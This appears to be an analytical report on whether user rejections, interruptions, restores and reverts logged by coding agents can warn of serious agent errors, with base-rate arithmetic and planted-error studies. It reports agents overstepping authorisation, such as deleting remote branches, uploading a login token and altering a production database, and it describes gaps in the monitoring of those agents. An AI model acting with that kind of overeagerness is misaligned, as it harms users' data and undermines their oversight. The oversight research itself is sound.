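# User rejections, reverts and rollbacks as leading indicators of coding agent errors

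## What coding agents record when users object

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code and runs commands to carry out a user's request. Widely used examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Earlier programming assistants suggested a line or two of code for the programmer to accept, whereas a coding agent takes dozens of actions in a row by itself. Some of those actions go wrong. The agent may delete files that somebody needed, copy a password to the wrong place, or introduce a bug that surfaces weeks later.

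Users object to a coding agent's work by refusing a proposed command, stopping the agent while it works, restoring files to an earlier state, undoing a change after it has been merged into the project, or filing a complaint. The tools automatically record many of these acts as telemetry, and these existing records might give early warning of errors. Objections could be a leading indicator, which changes before the harm occurs and helps predict it, or a lagging indicator, which changes afterwards. Applications for building permits, for example, are a leading indicator because they rise before construction does. Determining which kind of indicator objections are requires knowing when each kind of objection can occur and how much of it is logged.

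### Which errors matter

A user who sees a coding agent about to make a mistake can refuse the action with the same keystroke whether the mistake is minor or serious. For example, an agent might write nested one-line conditionals in a project whose team prefers plain if-statements. Someone can reformat the code in a minute or live with it. Another agent might run a script against the wrong database and delete the production table of customer orders. The shop would stop working, and the company could recover its data only if someone had kept a recent backup. Only the deletion is a consequential error, meaning an agent error that causes loss, exposure, an outage or a lasting defect, or that is hard to undo.

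Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of incidents in which an agent deleted remote branches (parallel lines of work in a project's history), uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a production database. In a case adapted from that log, a user had asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent matched a pattern against the list of remote branches and issued a delete command. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went past what the user had authorised. A hurried reader can mistake this kind of action for ordinary problem-solving.

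### When a user can object

A session is one working conversation with an agent. It consists of turns, each covering the agent's work between two user messages. Within a turn, the agent makes tool calls, which are single actions such as an edit or a command. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, examined a sample of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from the first week of June 2026. The median session had 3 turns and 13 tool calls and lasted 4.2 minutes. The 90th percentile was 15 turns and 111 tool calls. About 87% of the calls to the underlying language model came from the agent continuing its own work, and the rest directly followed a user's message, so users get few natural pauses in which to object.

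A user signal is any logged act in which a user refuses, stops, undoes or complains about an agent's work. Five kinds are separate acts, but pushback is an ordinary message, so an analyst has to read its wording to find the complaint.

| Signal | What the user does | When it comes | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Refuses a proposed action or plan | Before the action runs | The action itself |
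| Interruption | Stops the agent in the middle of a turn | Seconds or minutes into the turn | The rest of the turn |
| Pushback | Writes a message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure | Usually after the turn | Further work built on the mistake |
| Checkpoint restore | Returns files, the conversation or both to a saved state | After the turn, usually within the session | A bad edit reaching the shared project |
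| Revert | Makes a new commit that undoes an earlier one | Hours to weeks after the change | Further damage from a defect |
| Problem report | Tells the tool's maker or a colleague about a failure | At any time, often after the harm | The same failure elsewhere |

Only a rejection is certain to come before the action. An interruption may come before the harmful step of a turn or after the agent has already run it. A revert always comes after the mistaken change, though it may still come before that change has hurt anyone.

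### One task, from request to merge

According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, Claude Code logs an event for every prompt, including the prompt's time and length. The log leaves out the prompt's text unless someone turns on prompt logging.

The agent may begin by proposing a plan, such as deleting the discount module and then dropping the discount table from the database. In Claude Code's plan mode, edits stay blocked in most sessions until the user approves. According to Anthropic, the user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed automatically, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning. Choosing to keep planning is the earliest rejection available, since no project file has changed yet. Approval produces an event because it moves the session out of plan mode, but a rejection leaves the mode unchanged, so an analyst who watches only mode changes will miss it.

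The agent next tries to run the command that drops the table, and a permission prompt asks the user to allow that one action before it runs. The developer notices that the command points at the production database and answers No. Claude Code then writes a "tool_decision" event with the tool's name (here Bash, the command shell), the decision "reject" and the source "user_reject". It writes no result event because nothing ran. Under the default settings the event omits the command, so the record looks just like that of a refused code formatter. An administrator can turn on detailed logging to capture the command, but no documented attribute holds the user's reason.

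A developer may approve an action, then interrupt the agent while it is still working. Claude Code's documented events don't include one for an interruption in the middle of a turn. The closest is a decision with the source "user_abort", which means that the user dismissed a permission prompt without answering. When another program runs the session, the same label also covers a stop while a permission request is pending. To count ordinary interruptions, an analyst has to use the saved session transcripts, whose format Anthropic treats as internal and changes between versions.

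If the tool asks the user before each edit to the shop's code, a counter records every answer along with the file's programming language. Copilot's agent often edits several files without the user explicitly accepting the changes, according to GitHub's guide to code metrics. In the VS Code editor, Copilot still exports a count of accepted and rejected edits, according to Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry*, and GitHub describes an event that records the user's decision on an agent's edit. For the command-line version, AWS's *Analyzing GitHub Copilot Usage with CloudWatch and OpenTelemetry* lists only five metrics, which cover tokens, model response time, the number and duration of tool calls, and agent turns. None of them records user objections, so a company whose developers move from the editor to the command line loses its edit-rejection rate.

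Finally the agent makes a commit, a saved step in the project's history in the version-control system Git, and a colleague merges it into the main version. Claude Code counts the commits it makes. Since version 2.1.269 it can also log each commit's identifier and branch as separate fields, again only with detailed logging on. After the merge, objections mostly happen outside the agent. Three weeks later someone discovers that the deleted module also calculated sales tax and reverts the commit. Git records the revert but does not link it to the agent's session. The commit identifier could connect them, but squashing several commits into one at the merge replaces that identifier with a new one.

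Users may report a problem at any point. Claude Code and Codex both accept feedback through a command, and Claude Code sometimes shows a short survey about how the session is going, which is logged as its own event. Neither tool's log includes complaints filed in a team's own issue tracker.

### How the permission setting limits what a log can contain

The permission setting determines which actions need the user's approval, ranging from every action to none. Anthropic describes several such settings for Claude Code. Manual mode requires approval for most edits, shell commands and network access. A looser setting allows file edits and common file commands inside the working directory without approval. A bypass setting runs almost everything without approval, while a setting for automated pipelines denies any action that would otherwise prompt the user.

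In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges to go beyond the request or to serve hostile instructions. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode unless a setting or an exception for the organisation changes that. Anthropic wanted to address approval fatigue, in which users approve the great majority of permission prompts and, over time, stop paying attention to them.

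OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls in Codex, a sandbox that limits what the agent can technically reach and an approval policy that sets when it must ask permission. In the recommended preset for version-controlled folders, Codex reads, edits and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks before editing elsewhere or using the network. Under a stricter policy, only read operations known to be safe run automatically. Another policy removes approval prompts altogether. Users can also send approval requests to a reviewer agent.

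A week without rejections may therefore mean that the agent proposed nothing objectionable, or that the tool never asked the user. The prompts that remain in auto mode are also unusual. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. These prompts appear when the agent has been running into limits, so rejecting one isn't directly comparable to rejecting a prompt in Manual mode. Tool makers also keep changing when their tools ask. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that denies any call that would otherwise wait for a user's answer and lets the turn continue.

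Claude Code logs changes of permission mode during a session, including the old mode, the new mode and often what triggered the change. A user who switches from auto back to Manual after an unpleasant surprise arguably shows distrust without rejecting anything, but the same switch may only mean that the user is about to start delicate work.

### A person's choice or a standing rule

Even a logged rejection may not have come from a person. Claude Code's decision event has a source field with six values. Two, "user_reject" and "user_abort", mark refusals, and two others mark a one-time or lasting approval. "hook" means a script installed by the user or the organisation decided. "config" means the decision came from saved rules, company policy, the active permission mode or the tool being inherently safe, but the event does not record which of these applied.

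Logs from interactive sessions distinguish a user's own choices from standing rules fairly well. If a developer chooses "don't ask again" for a test command and the agent runs it fifty more times, the log shows one lasting approval by the user and fifty decisions by "config". In sessions run by a script or through Anthropic's software development kit, the same history shows fifty-one user approvals. Rejections are also logged differently. When ten calls match a deny rule in the user's personal settings, an interactive session logs ten "config" rejections, but a scripted session logs ten user rejections, although nobody was at the keyboard. Pooling both kinds of session therefore counts some decisions made by rules as decisions made by users.

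Software updates can also change rejection counts. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged failed permission requests, such as those where the input stream closed, as "user_reject". It now logs them as "config". A chart spanning that update could show a drop in rejections even if users' behavior didn't change.

Refusals can also come from automatic reviewers. According to Anthropic, Cowork, a related agent in its desktop app, logs its classifier's decisions as "config" but adds a separate field for the verdict, which records whether the classifier allowed the action, blocked it or failed to reach a verdict. Analysts can use this field to separate the classifier's refusals from those made by people.

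Codex also records whether a decision came from the configuration or the user. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists a counter of approval requests whose outcomes include approval for one action, approval for the session, denial and abort. Codex sends this counter to OpenAI by default as part of its anonymous usage data. The event export that customers could analyse is off until they enable it, so OpenAI may have a record of refusals that its customers lack.

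### What a checkpoint brings back

A checkpoint is a saved state that the user can return to. Claude Code makes one before each user prompt, keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints, and offers to restore the code, the conversation or both. Anthropic says that it tracks changes made through its file-editing tools but not through shell commands, and that it usually misses edits made by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) or outside the session. If the shop's agent had deleted a file with a shell command, restoring a checkpoint would not bring the file back. Anthropic describes a narrower function in the kit for programmers, which restores files and leaves the conversation intact.

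Copilot's command-line version has a broader rollback, which restores the whole workspace to its state at an earlier prompt. It undoes the effects of shell commands and the user's own manual edits, and deletes files created since. GitHub warns that users cannot reverse a rollback, and that it permanently removes all later snapshots and session history. A rollback can therefore erase the local record of the turns that led the user to it. Neither tool's file snapshots would recover a table dropped from a remote production database.

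Restores are hard to count. Claude Code has no documented event for them. A typed "/rewind" may show up as a command name in the prompt event, but users can also open the rewind menu by pressing Escape twice, and they can use it to summarise a long conversation instead of restoring. For Codex, OpenAI's catalogue lists a counter of undo actions, but Vaughan (2026) reports in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* that the experimental undo command had been removed and that version 0.125 had no production-ready replacement, so users fell back on Git. A low undo count from that period would reflect the command's removal more than user satisfaction.

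A restore is also weaker evidence of an error than it seems. The uses Anthropic recommends for checkpoints include trying alternative approaches as well as recovering from mistakes. After a conversation restore, Claude Code puts the old prompt back in the input field for editing, so the user may have restored only to reword the request.

### Three meanings of "leading"

A user's rejection can work as an early signal by stopping the action itself. A developer who refuses to let an agent drop a database table prevents the loss, whether or not refusals predict errors in general. But because the command never ran, nobody can observe what it would have done, and someone has to judge from the command and its context whether it was dangerous. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real overeager actions, selected from sessions where an employee had denied the action or where someone or something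 had flagged it afterwards, so denials alone evidently did not supply every case.

A signal can also predict trouble later in the same project. Three rejections and a restore on Monday might be early signs of a defect that the team finds a month later, in code that drew no objection. Even a revert, which comes after the mistake it corrects, could be a leading indicator if one reverted change makes another more likely. Testing this requires linking sessions to a repository and its commits. Claude Code can export identifiers for both, but only if the administrator turns on two separate options. Any link between objections and later defects would be harder to interpret because an old, tangled codebase may produce more of both without either causing the other.

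Finally, the overall rate of objections may rise across a company or a product before incidents do, for instance after a model change. But the rate also depends on how many prompts users answer. Suppose users answer 1,000 permission prompts in a month and refuse 50. The company then switches to auto mode, and the next month users answer 100 prompts and refuse 10. Refusals have fallen by 80% and the refusal rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, but the agent may be no better or worse than before. A rise in the rate could count as a warning only if the permission settings, the software version and the mix of users stayed roughly the same.

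## How much information a refusal can carry

Even under a fixed permission setting, a refusal is a useful warning only if users refuse dangerous commands more often than harmless ones. The same condition applies to medical tests and security alarms. Doctors and security staff use a few standard formulas to work out how much a test result or alarm should change their estimate of the danger.

### The arithmetic of a warning sign

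In this section, a command is dangerous if running it would cause a consequential error. Each command a user approves or refuses falls into one of four groups: refused and dangerous (a), approved and dangerous (b), refused and harmless (c), or approved and harmless (d).

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of dangerous commands that users refuse | a / (a + b) |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless commands that users refuse | c / (c + d) |
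| Base rate | Share of all commands that are dangerous | (a + b) / (a + b + c + d) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of refused commands that are dangerous | a / (a + c) |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more often users refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one | sensitivity / false-alarm rate |

It is easy to confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, but they can be very far apart. Bayes' theorem connects them:

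positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The likelihood ratio gives a shortcut for updating odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) explains that the odds of disease after a test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. *Medical Diagnostic Tests* rates a ratio between 5 and 10 as strong evidence and a ratio above 10 as convincing.

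Even convincing evidence can leave a rare condition unlikely. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 99. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because there are so many healthy people that the 1% who wrongly test positive outnumber the sick.

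Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces that share only from 66% to 58%, so false alarms matter much more than misses. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

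### One refusal, worked through

Two of the three numbers needed for coding agents come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands that researchers planted in an experiment, and ordinary users refuse 3% of all permission prompts. Nobody has published a good figure for the third number, the base rate of dangerous commands, so the rate of one in 1,000 used here is an assumption. With these numbers, a million prompts would divide up as follows.

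| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 136 | 864 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 29,864 | 969,136 | 999,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

The false-alarm rate is 29,864 / 999,000, or just under 3%, and the likelihood ratio is about 4.5. A refusal raises the chance that a command was dangerous from 0.1% to about 0.45% (the positive predictive value, 136 / 30,000), so someone reading through refused commands would find one dangerous command in roughly every 220. An approval lowers the chance only slightly, to 0.089%.

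This result is only a rough guide because the two measured rates come from different populations. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, whereas the 3% comes from people working on their own projects. Testers may care less about somebody else's files, or they may pay more attention because they are being watched. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to spot.

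Since the 3% covers all prompts, dangerous and harmless, the positive predictive value is sensitivity × base rate / share refused. A refusal therefore multiplies the chance of danger by 13.6 / 3, or about 4.5, whatever the base rate is. But the resulting chance depends on the assumed base rate. It is about 4.5% if one command in 100 is dangerous, and about 0.045% if one in 10,000 is. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* covers a similar problem in medicine, where the base rate is highly uncertain but the test's error rates are reliably known, whereas for refusals the error rates are uncertain too.

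Even if users refused every dangerous command, only about 3.2% of refusals would concern one if users still refused 3% of harmless commands. For half of refusals to concern dangerous commands at the current sensitivity, users would have to refuse only one harmless command in about 7,300. That is unrealistic and undesirable, since people have good reasons to refuse harmless commands. For example, they may dislike the approach or want to run the command themselves.

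An analyst can learn more from a refusal by looking at what the user refused. Suppose that one in 20 commands that delete database tables is dangerous. If the likelihood ratio is still 4.5, a refusal raises the chance that the command was dangerous from 5% to about 19%, which is well worth investigating. But this only works if detailed logging is on, so that the command is in the log.

Agreement between people would also make refusals more informative. Suppose two developers answered the same prompt separately, each with the error rates above. If both refused, the likelihood ratios would multiply to about 21 and the chance of danger would rise to 2%, but they would both refuse fewer than 2% of the dangerous commands. If one refusal were enough to flag a command, *Optimization of Case Definitions for Sensitivity as a Preventive Strategy* gives the combined sensitivity as 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂),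 which here is about 25%. The false-alarm rate would double to about 6%, so each flag would carry slightly less information than a single developer's refusal. These figures assume that the two developers' mistakes are independent. Two refusals by one user in one session are far from independent, because a cautious user refuses more of everything.

### What fatigue does to the signal

The 13.6% is an average over sessions of different lengths. In the same experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the share of all prompts refused stays at 3% and the base rate stays at one in 1,000, the results are as follows.

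| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a refused command was dangerous | Refusals per dangerous command found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 5.7 | 0.57% | 176 |
| 13.6% (average) | 4.5 | 0.45% | 221 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 1.7 | 0.17% | 600 |

A user who refused 3% of prompts at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, so their refusals would have a likelihood ratio of 1. A tired user who catches 5% of the dangerous prompts isn't doing much better.

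This result depends heavily on the assumption that the 3% stays constant. If tired users refuse less of everything, and their overall refusal rate falls to 0.9%, the likelihood ratio rises back to about 5.6. Fatigue would then make refusals rarer, but each one would be almost as informative as an early refusal. To find out which is happening, an analyst would need the refusal rate at each point in a session as well as the overall average.

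Rarity may have a similar effect. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats a medical test's sensitivity as independent, for practical purposes, of how common the disease is. People's detection rates are less stable. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches for weapons in baggage and signs of disease in medical images. When targets were rarer, people became much more reluctant to report one, although their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Earlier experiments had found that rarity alone could raise the share of missed targets from 10% to 30% or 40%.

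When people become more reluctant to report a target, their false alarms usually fall too, so users who rarely see a dangerous command might refuse fewer commands, both dangerous and safe. It is unclear how far this applies to coding agents, because reading a shell command differs from searching an image, and the smaller studies in the analysis tended to report larger effects. The shift was also stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and a user who refuses a command usually never finds out whether the refusal was right.

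### Why safety managers count small events

Refusals are attractive as an indicator partly because they are so common. Industrial safety managers have long used frequent minor events to learn about rare disasters. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) found that two influential documents on the subject each used "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently, but he thought the labels mattered little. He thought an organisation should count harmful events directly if they happen often enough to give a meaningful rate, and otherwise count the nearest events in the chain of causes that do. A large software company might be able to count deleted databases, while a single team would have to count something more common.

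Common events can warn of rare ones only if both come from the same hazard. At BP's Texas City refinery, the rate of recorded injuries before the explosion of March 2005 was a third of the industry average. Over roughly the same period, spills and other releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The injury rate mostly reflected falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with explosions. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed monthly records from ten construction organisations and found no association between their rates of recordable injuries and their fatalities. If most refusals are about coding style or unwanted edits, the refusal rate could likewise be unrelated to serious errors.

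Chance is another obstacle. Hallowell and colleagues attributed 96–98% of the variation in injury rates to chance. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours of work could have a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66 injuries per 200,000 hours.

Refusals are common enough to give a much steadier rate, but very few of them involve dangerous commands. Suppose the agent in the worked example proposed 2,000 dangerous commands per million instead of 1,000. Users would refuse about 106 more commands, raising the total from 30,000 to 30,106. Even if every refusal were independent, chance alone would typically move that total by about 170. A company comparing two months would need roughly 20 million prompts in each for the doubling to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. On these assumptions, the overall refusal rate is nearly useless for detecting a rise in dangerous commands, although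 it might still reveal a broad drop in quality that users notice every day.

A company should still pay attention to individual refusals. Hopkins distinguishes events that a company can usefully count from warning signs that it should investigate one at a time. An unusually cold temperature incident at the Longford gas plant in Australia should have served as a warning before the explosion there, though nobody could have calculated a rate from it. A user's refusal to let an agent drop a production table is the same kind of warning.

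### When the mix of settings changes

Permission settings also affect the number of refusals. Suppose an agent proposes 50 commands that would normally need approval in each of 1,000 sessions. If 20% of the sessions run without permission prompts, users answer 40,000 prompts and, at a 3% refusal rate, refuse 1,200. If that share rises to 40%, they answer 30,000 and refuse 900, so refusals fall by a quarter even though the agent hasn't changed. These shares are illustrative, but Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

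Meanwhile the harm goes up slightly. At one dangerous command per 1,000, 50 of the 50,000 proposed commands are dangerous. With 20% of sessions unprompted, users see 40 of these and refuse between five and six. With 40% unprompted, they see 30 and refuse about four. If nothing else blocks the rest, the number of dangerous commands that run rises from about 45 to 46, while a manager watching the refusal count would see an improvement.

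Dividing refusals by prompts removes part of the problem. The refusal rate stays at 3% in both cases only if the users who turned off prompts had been refusing at the same rate as everyone else. If they had refused only 1% of their prompts, as seems plausible for people who find prompts a nuisance, the rate among the remaining users would be about 3.7%. The rate would rise by more than a fifth even though nobody had changed their mind about any command.

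Users may also turn off prompts just before they need them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled a similar problem in hospitals, where staff could temporarily mute automatic warnings of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. With muting, the prediction model's accuracy fell to 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered early false alarms, and muting those hid the later alerts that mattered. A long, complicated coding session may likewise produce many tedious prompts, and a user who switches them off will miss a later prompt about a dangerous action.

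Dangerous commands that never reach a user should therefore count as misses. If users see only 60% of dangerous commands and refuse 13.6% of those, refusals catch about 8% of the total. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the damage, and the log could not have contained a refusal for the automatically approved actions.

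The count also becomes easy to manipulate once someone's pay or reputation depends on it. Hopkins warns that managers who are held accountable for an indicator have a reason to manage the indicator instead of the hazard. A team under pressure to reduce its refusals could do so in a minute by turning off prompts.

### Harm that a refusal prevents

Checking whether harm follows refusals can give the wrong answer about what refusals indicate, because a correct refusal prevents the harm that would have been recorded. In the worked example, users were 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. But an analyst who had only the outcomes would find no harm after 30,000 refusals and 864 harmful outcomes after 970,000 approvals, and might wrongly conclude that a refusal indicates a safe command.

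Medical researchers know this problem well. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a high-risk prediction with fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the prediction looks wrong. The models that lead to the most successful treatment may therefore appear the least accurate.

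A fall in accuracy can mean either that a model helped or that it did harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this mathematically for a simplified case in which doctors use a model to treat only high-risk patients. A drop in the model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients means that the model helped if nobody received the treatment before, but that it did harm if everybody did, because low-risk patients have lost a treatment that was working. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how people acted on the predictions.

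A refusal both predicts that a command would do harm and stops that command from running, so teams with more refusals can have either more harm or less. Suppose two teams each see 100 dangerous commands. The more careful team refuses 50 and the other refuses 10, so the careful team has more refusals and less harm. If instead both teams refuse 10% of dangerous commands, but one team's agent proposes twice as many, that team has twice the refusals and twice the harm. Real teams can differ in both ways, so the correlation between refusals and harm could be positive, negative or close to zero.

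Harm later in the session is easier to study. A refusal stops one command, but it doesn't necessarily correct the misunderstanding behind that command, and the agent may try to reach the same result in another way. Outcome data can show whether sessions contain more errors after a refusal than similar sessions without one. This comparison will underestimate the risk to the extent that users become more careful after refusing.

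### Studies that avoid the problem

Researchers can avoid the problem by planting errors and measuring sensitivity directly from users' answers. They decide in advance which commands are dangerous, show them to users and make sure that nothing harmful runs, whatever the users answer. Airports have done this for years by projecting images of weapons and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the projected threats were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. This is encouraging for planted commands, because the link held even though the projected images often look artificial. But it took about 100 images per screener to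 measure an individual's performance with acceptable reliability, so a single planted command is very weak evidence about any one user.

Planting dangerous commands can also change how users behave. Airports show screeners fake threats partly to keep them alert, and a coding study that planted commands often enough to measure each user might make users unusually watchful.

Regrading uses real sessions instead. Reviewers judge every proposed command by what it would have done, whether or not the user let it run, and ideally without knowing the user's answer. This restores the 136 prevented errors to the data. Reviewers must look at approved commands as well as refused ones to calculate sensitivity. In the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 approved commands would contain about one dangerous command, and finding 100 would mean reading about 112,000.

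A model could do the first round of reading, but here too the low base rate means that most of the commands it flagged would be harmless. When Anthropic tested its auto-mode classifier, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager ones. At those rates, it would flag about 4,600 of the 970,000 approved commands, and roughly 720 of those would be dangerous. People would still have to check the flagged commands, but 4,600 is a manageable number. With only 52 overeager actions in the test, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of those 52 also came from employees' denials, so they can't be used to estimate what share of dangerous actions employees deny.

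Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomised trials for medical models, in which some hospitals or teams use the model and others don't. A software company could similarly assign teams at random to different permission settings and compare the damage. This would measure how much harm the prompts prevent, including harm nobody would otherwise have known about. It would not show how many refusals were correct. The trial would also need a great many sessions, because serious errors are rare.

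## Experiments with planted errors

In 2026, several research groups planted errors in work that people were checking. People caught about 14% of the errors in one experiment and about 60% in another. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the studies counted as an error.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The 13.6% in the worked example comes from an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and did not know that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did not run it, because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 refused the command and 910 approved it.

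With this many people, chance could move the result by only about two percentage points either way. The main doubt is how well the test resembles ordinary work. Testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But the planted command replaced an ordinary one, so it probably had little to do with the work around it. That would make it easier to spot than a real agent's dangerous command, which usually follows a series of plausible steps.

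It is also unclear how closely the testers resembled working developers. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article but developers in the caption of its chart, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced. People who test finished software for a living may have less practice than developers at reading shell commands.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can be used to estimate the rate for the whole group, but not how the chance of noticing varied between testers. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance, or 14% of them may have read every prompt carefully while the rest read none. In the second case, a refusal from a known careful reader would be strong evidence of danger, and a company could learn a lot by finding out who those readers are.

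Anthropic did not publish how often the same testers refused harmless commands, so the worked example uses the overall refusal rate of ordinary users.

Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because a low human catch rate supported its decision to make auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. It announced that decision in the same article as the study. The outside vendor recorded the answers and Anthropic gave the raw counts, which makes the main figure easier to trust. Willison readily accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. But a replication by researchers with no stake in the product, using developers' own projects, would be much more convincing.

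### An assistant that oversteps

People did far better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 adults who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other seven, such as reading recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for.

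In one group, 34 participants approved or denied every action separately. They denied 142 of the 238 actions that overstepped (59.6%) and about 6% of the required actions. The 6% is the false-alarm figure missing from Anthropic's study. Participants were therefore roughly ten times as likely to deny an overstep as a required action, a likelihood ratio more than twice the 4.5 in the worked example. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a denial would still be right only about 1% of the time.

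For this protection, each participant answered 18 prompts, which took an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds each. About a tenth of GitHub Copilot sessions contain 111 or more tool calls. If the agent asked for approval of every call, a user deciding at the same pace would need about 15 minutes for 111 calls.

Several features of the experiment probably helped people notice the oversteps. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Oversteps also made up more than a third of all actions. Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary coding, and people searching for rare targets become reluctant to report them. Participants had also just answered eight questions about which actions an assistant should take without asking.

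Denial rates varied greatly by action. Of the 34 participants, 27 stopped the assistant from posting publicly that the user was travelling, but only four stopped it from calling the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted the call as an overstep because nobody had asked for it, but many participants may have been glad of it. Excluding the airport call, participants denied 68% of the oversteps. Some of the misses in this study may therefore be approvals that people meant to give. Such approvals are much less likely when the planted item is a clearly dangerous command.

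A second group of 35 participants wrote rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask first or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant still asked them about most decisions. When it asked about an overstep, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action separately.

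Part of this gap arises because the people most opposed to a kind of action had already banned it, so they never saw the prompt. But even if those bans count as refusals, this group stopped only 97 of 245 oversteps, or 40%. Its members saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but they also spent time writing rules, and their total of 129 seconds was not reliably shorter than the other group's. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, but the gap in protection was at least as large among the randomly assigned participants. Participants in both groups felt similarly in control, so their sense of control would not have revealed the difference in protection.

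### Wrong lines in code completions

Code completion tools suggest code at the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 55 students in a second programming course at Temple University. The students had an hour to solve a standard Java exercise with a completion tool that suggested one line at a time. The researchers did not warn them that some suggestions would not fit what they were doing. For example, a student building a counter might see a line that subtracted one instead of adding it.

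| Behaviour | Average per student | Link with accepting planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a line with Tab and leaving it alone | 17.1 times | Strongly associated with more errors accepted (correlation 0.73) |
| Typing the suggested line out by hand | 1.3 times | Associated with fewer errors accepted |
| Accepting a line, then editing it at once | 17.7 times | Not associated with fewer errors accepted |
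| Accepting a line, then deleting it at once | 0.6 times | Not associated with fewer errors accepted |
| Time before acting on a suggestion | 12.2 seconds | Longer times weakly associated with fewer errors accepted (correlation −0.26) |

The strong correlation is less impressive than it looks, because accepting a planted line with Tab also counts towards a student's Tab acceptance rate. A student who pressed Tab on every suggestion and moved on would fail every check by definition. A better test would compare students' acceptance rates for genuine and planted suggestions.

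The link with time is weak and, with 55 students, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A long pause could mean that a student was reading carefully or was confused. An experienced programmer may also recognise a bad line instantly and keep typing.

Students could still repair a planted error after accepting it. The study scored an immediate edit or deletion as a rejection but did not track much later changes. Students who accepted more planted errors passed only slightly fewer tests at the end (correlation −0.17). Those who ran their code more often also tended to accept more planted errors, perhaps because they accepted lines quickly and relied on the tests to find mistakes.

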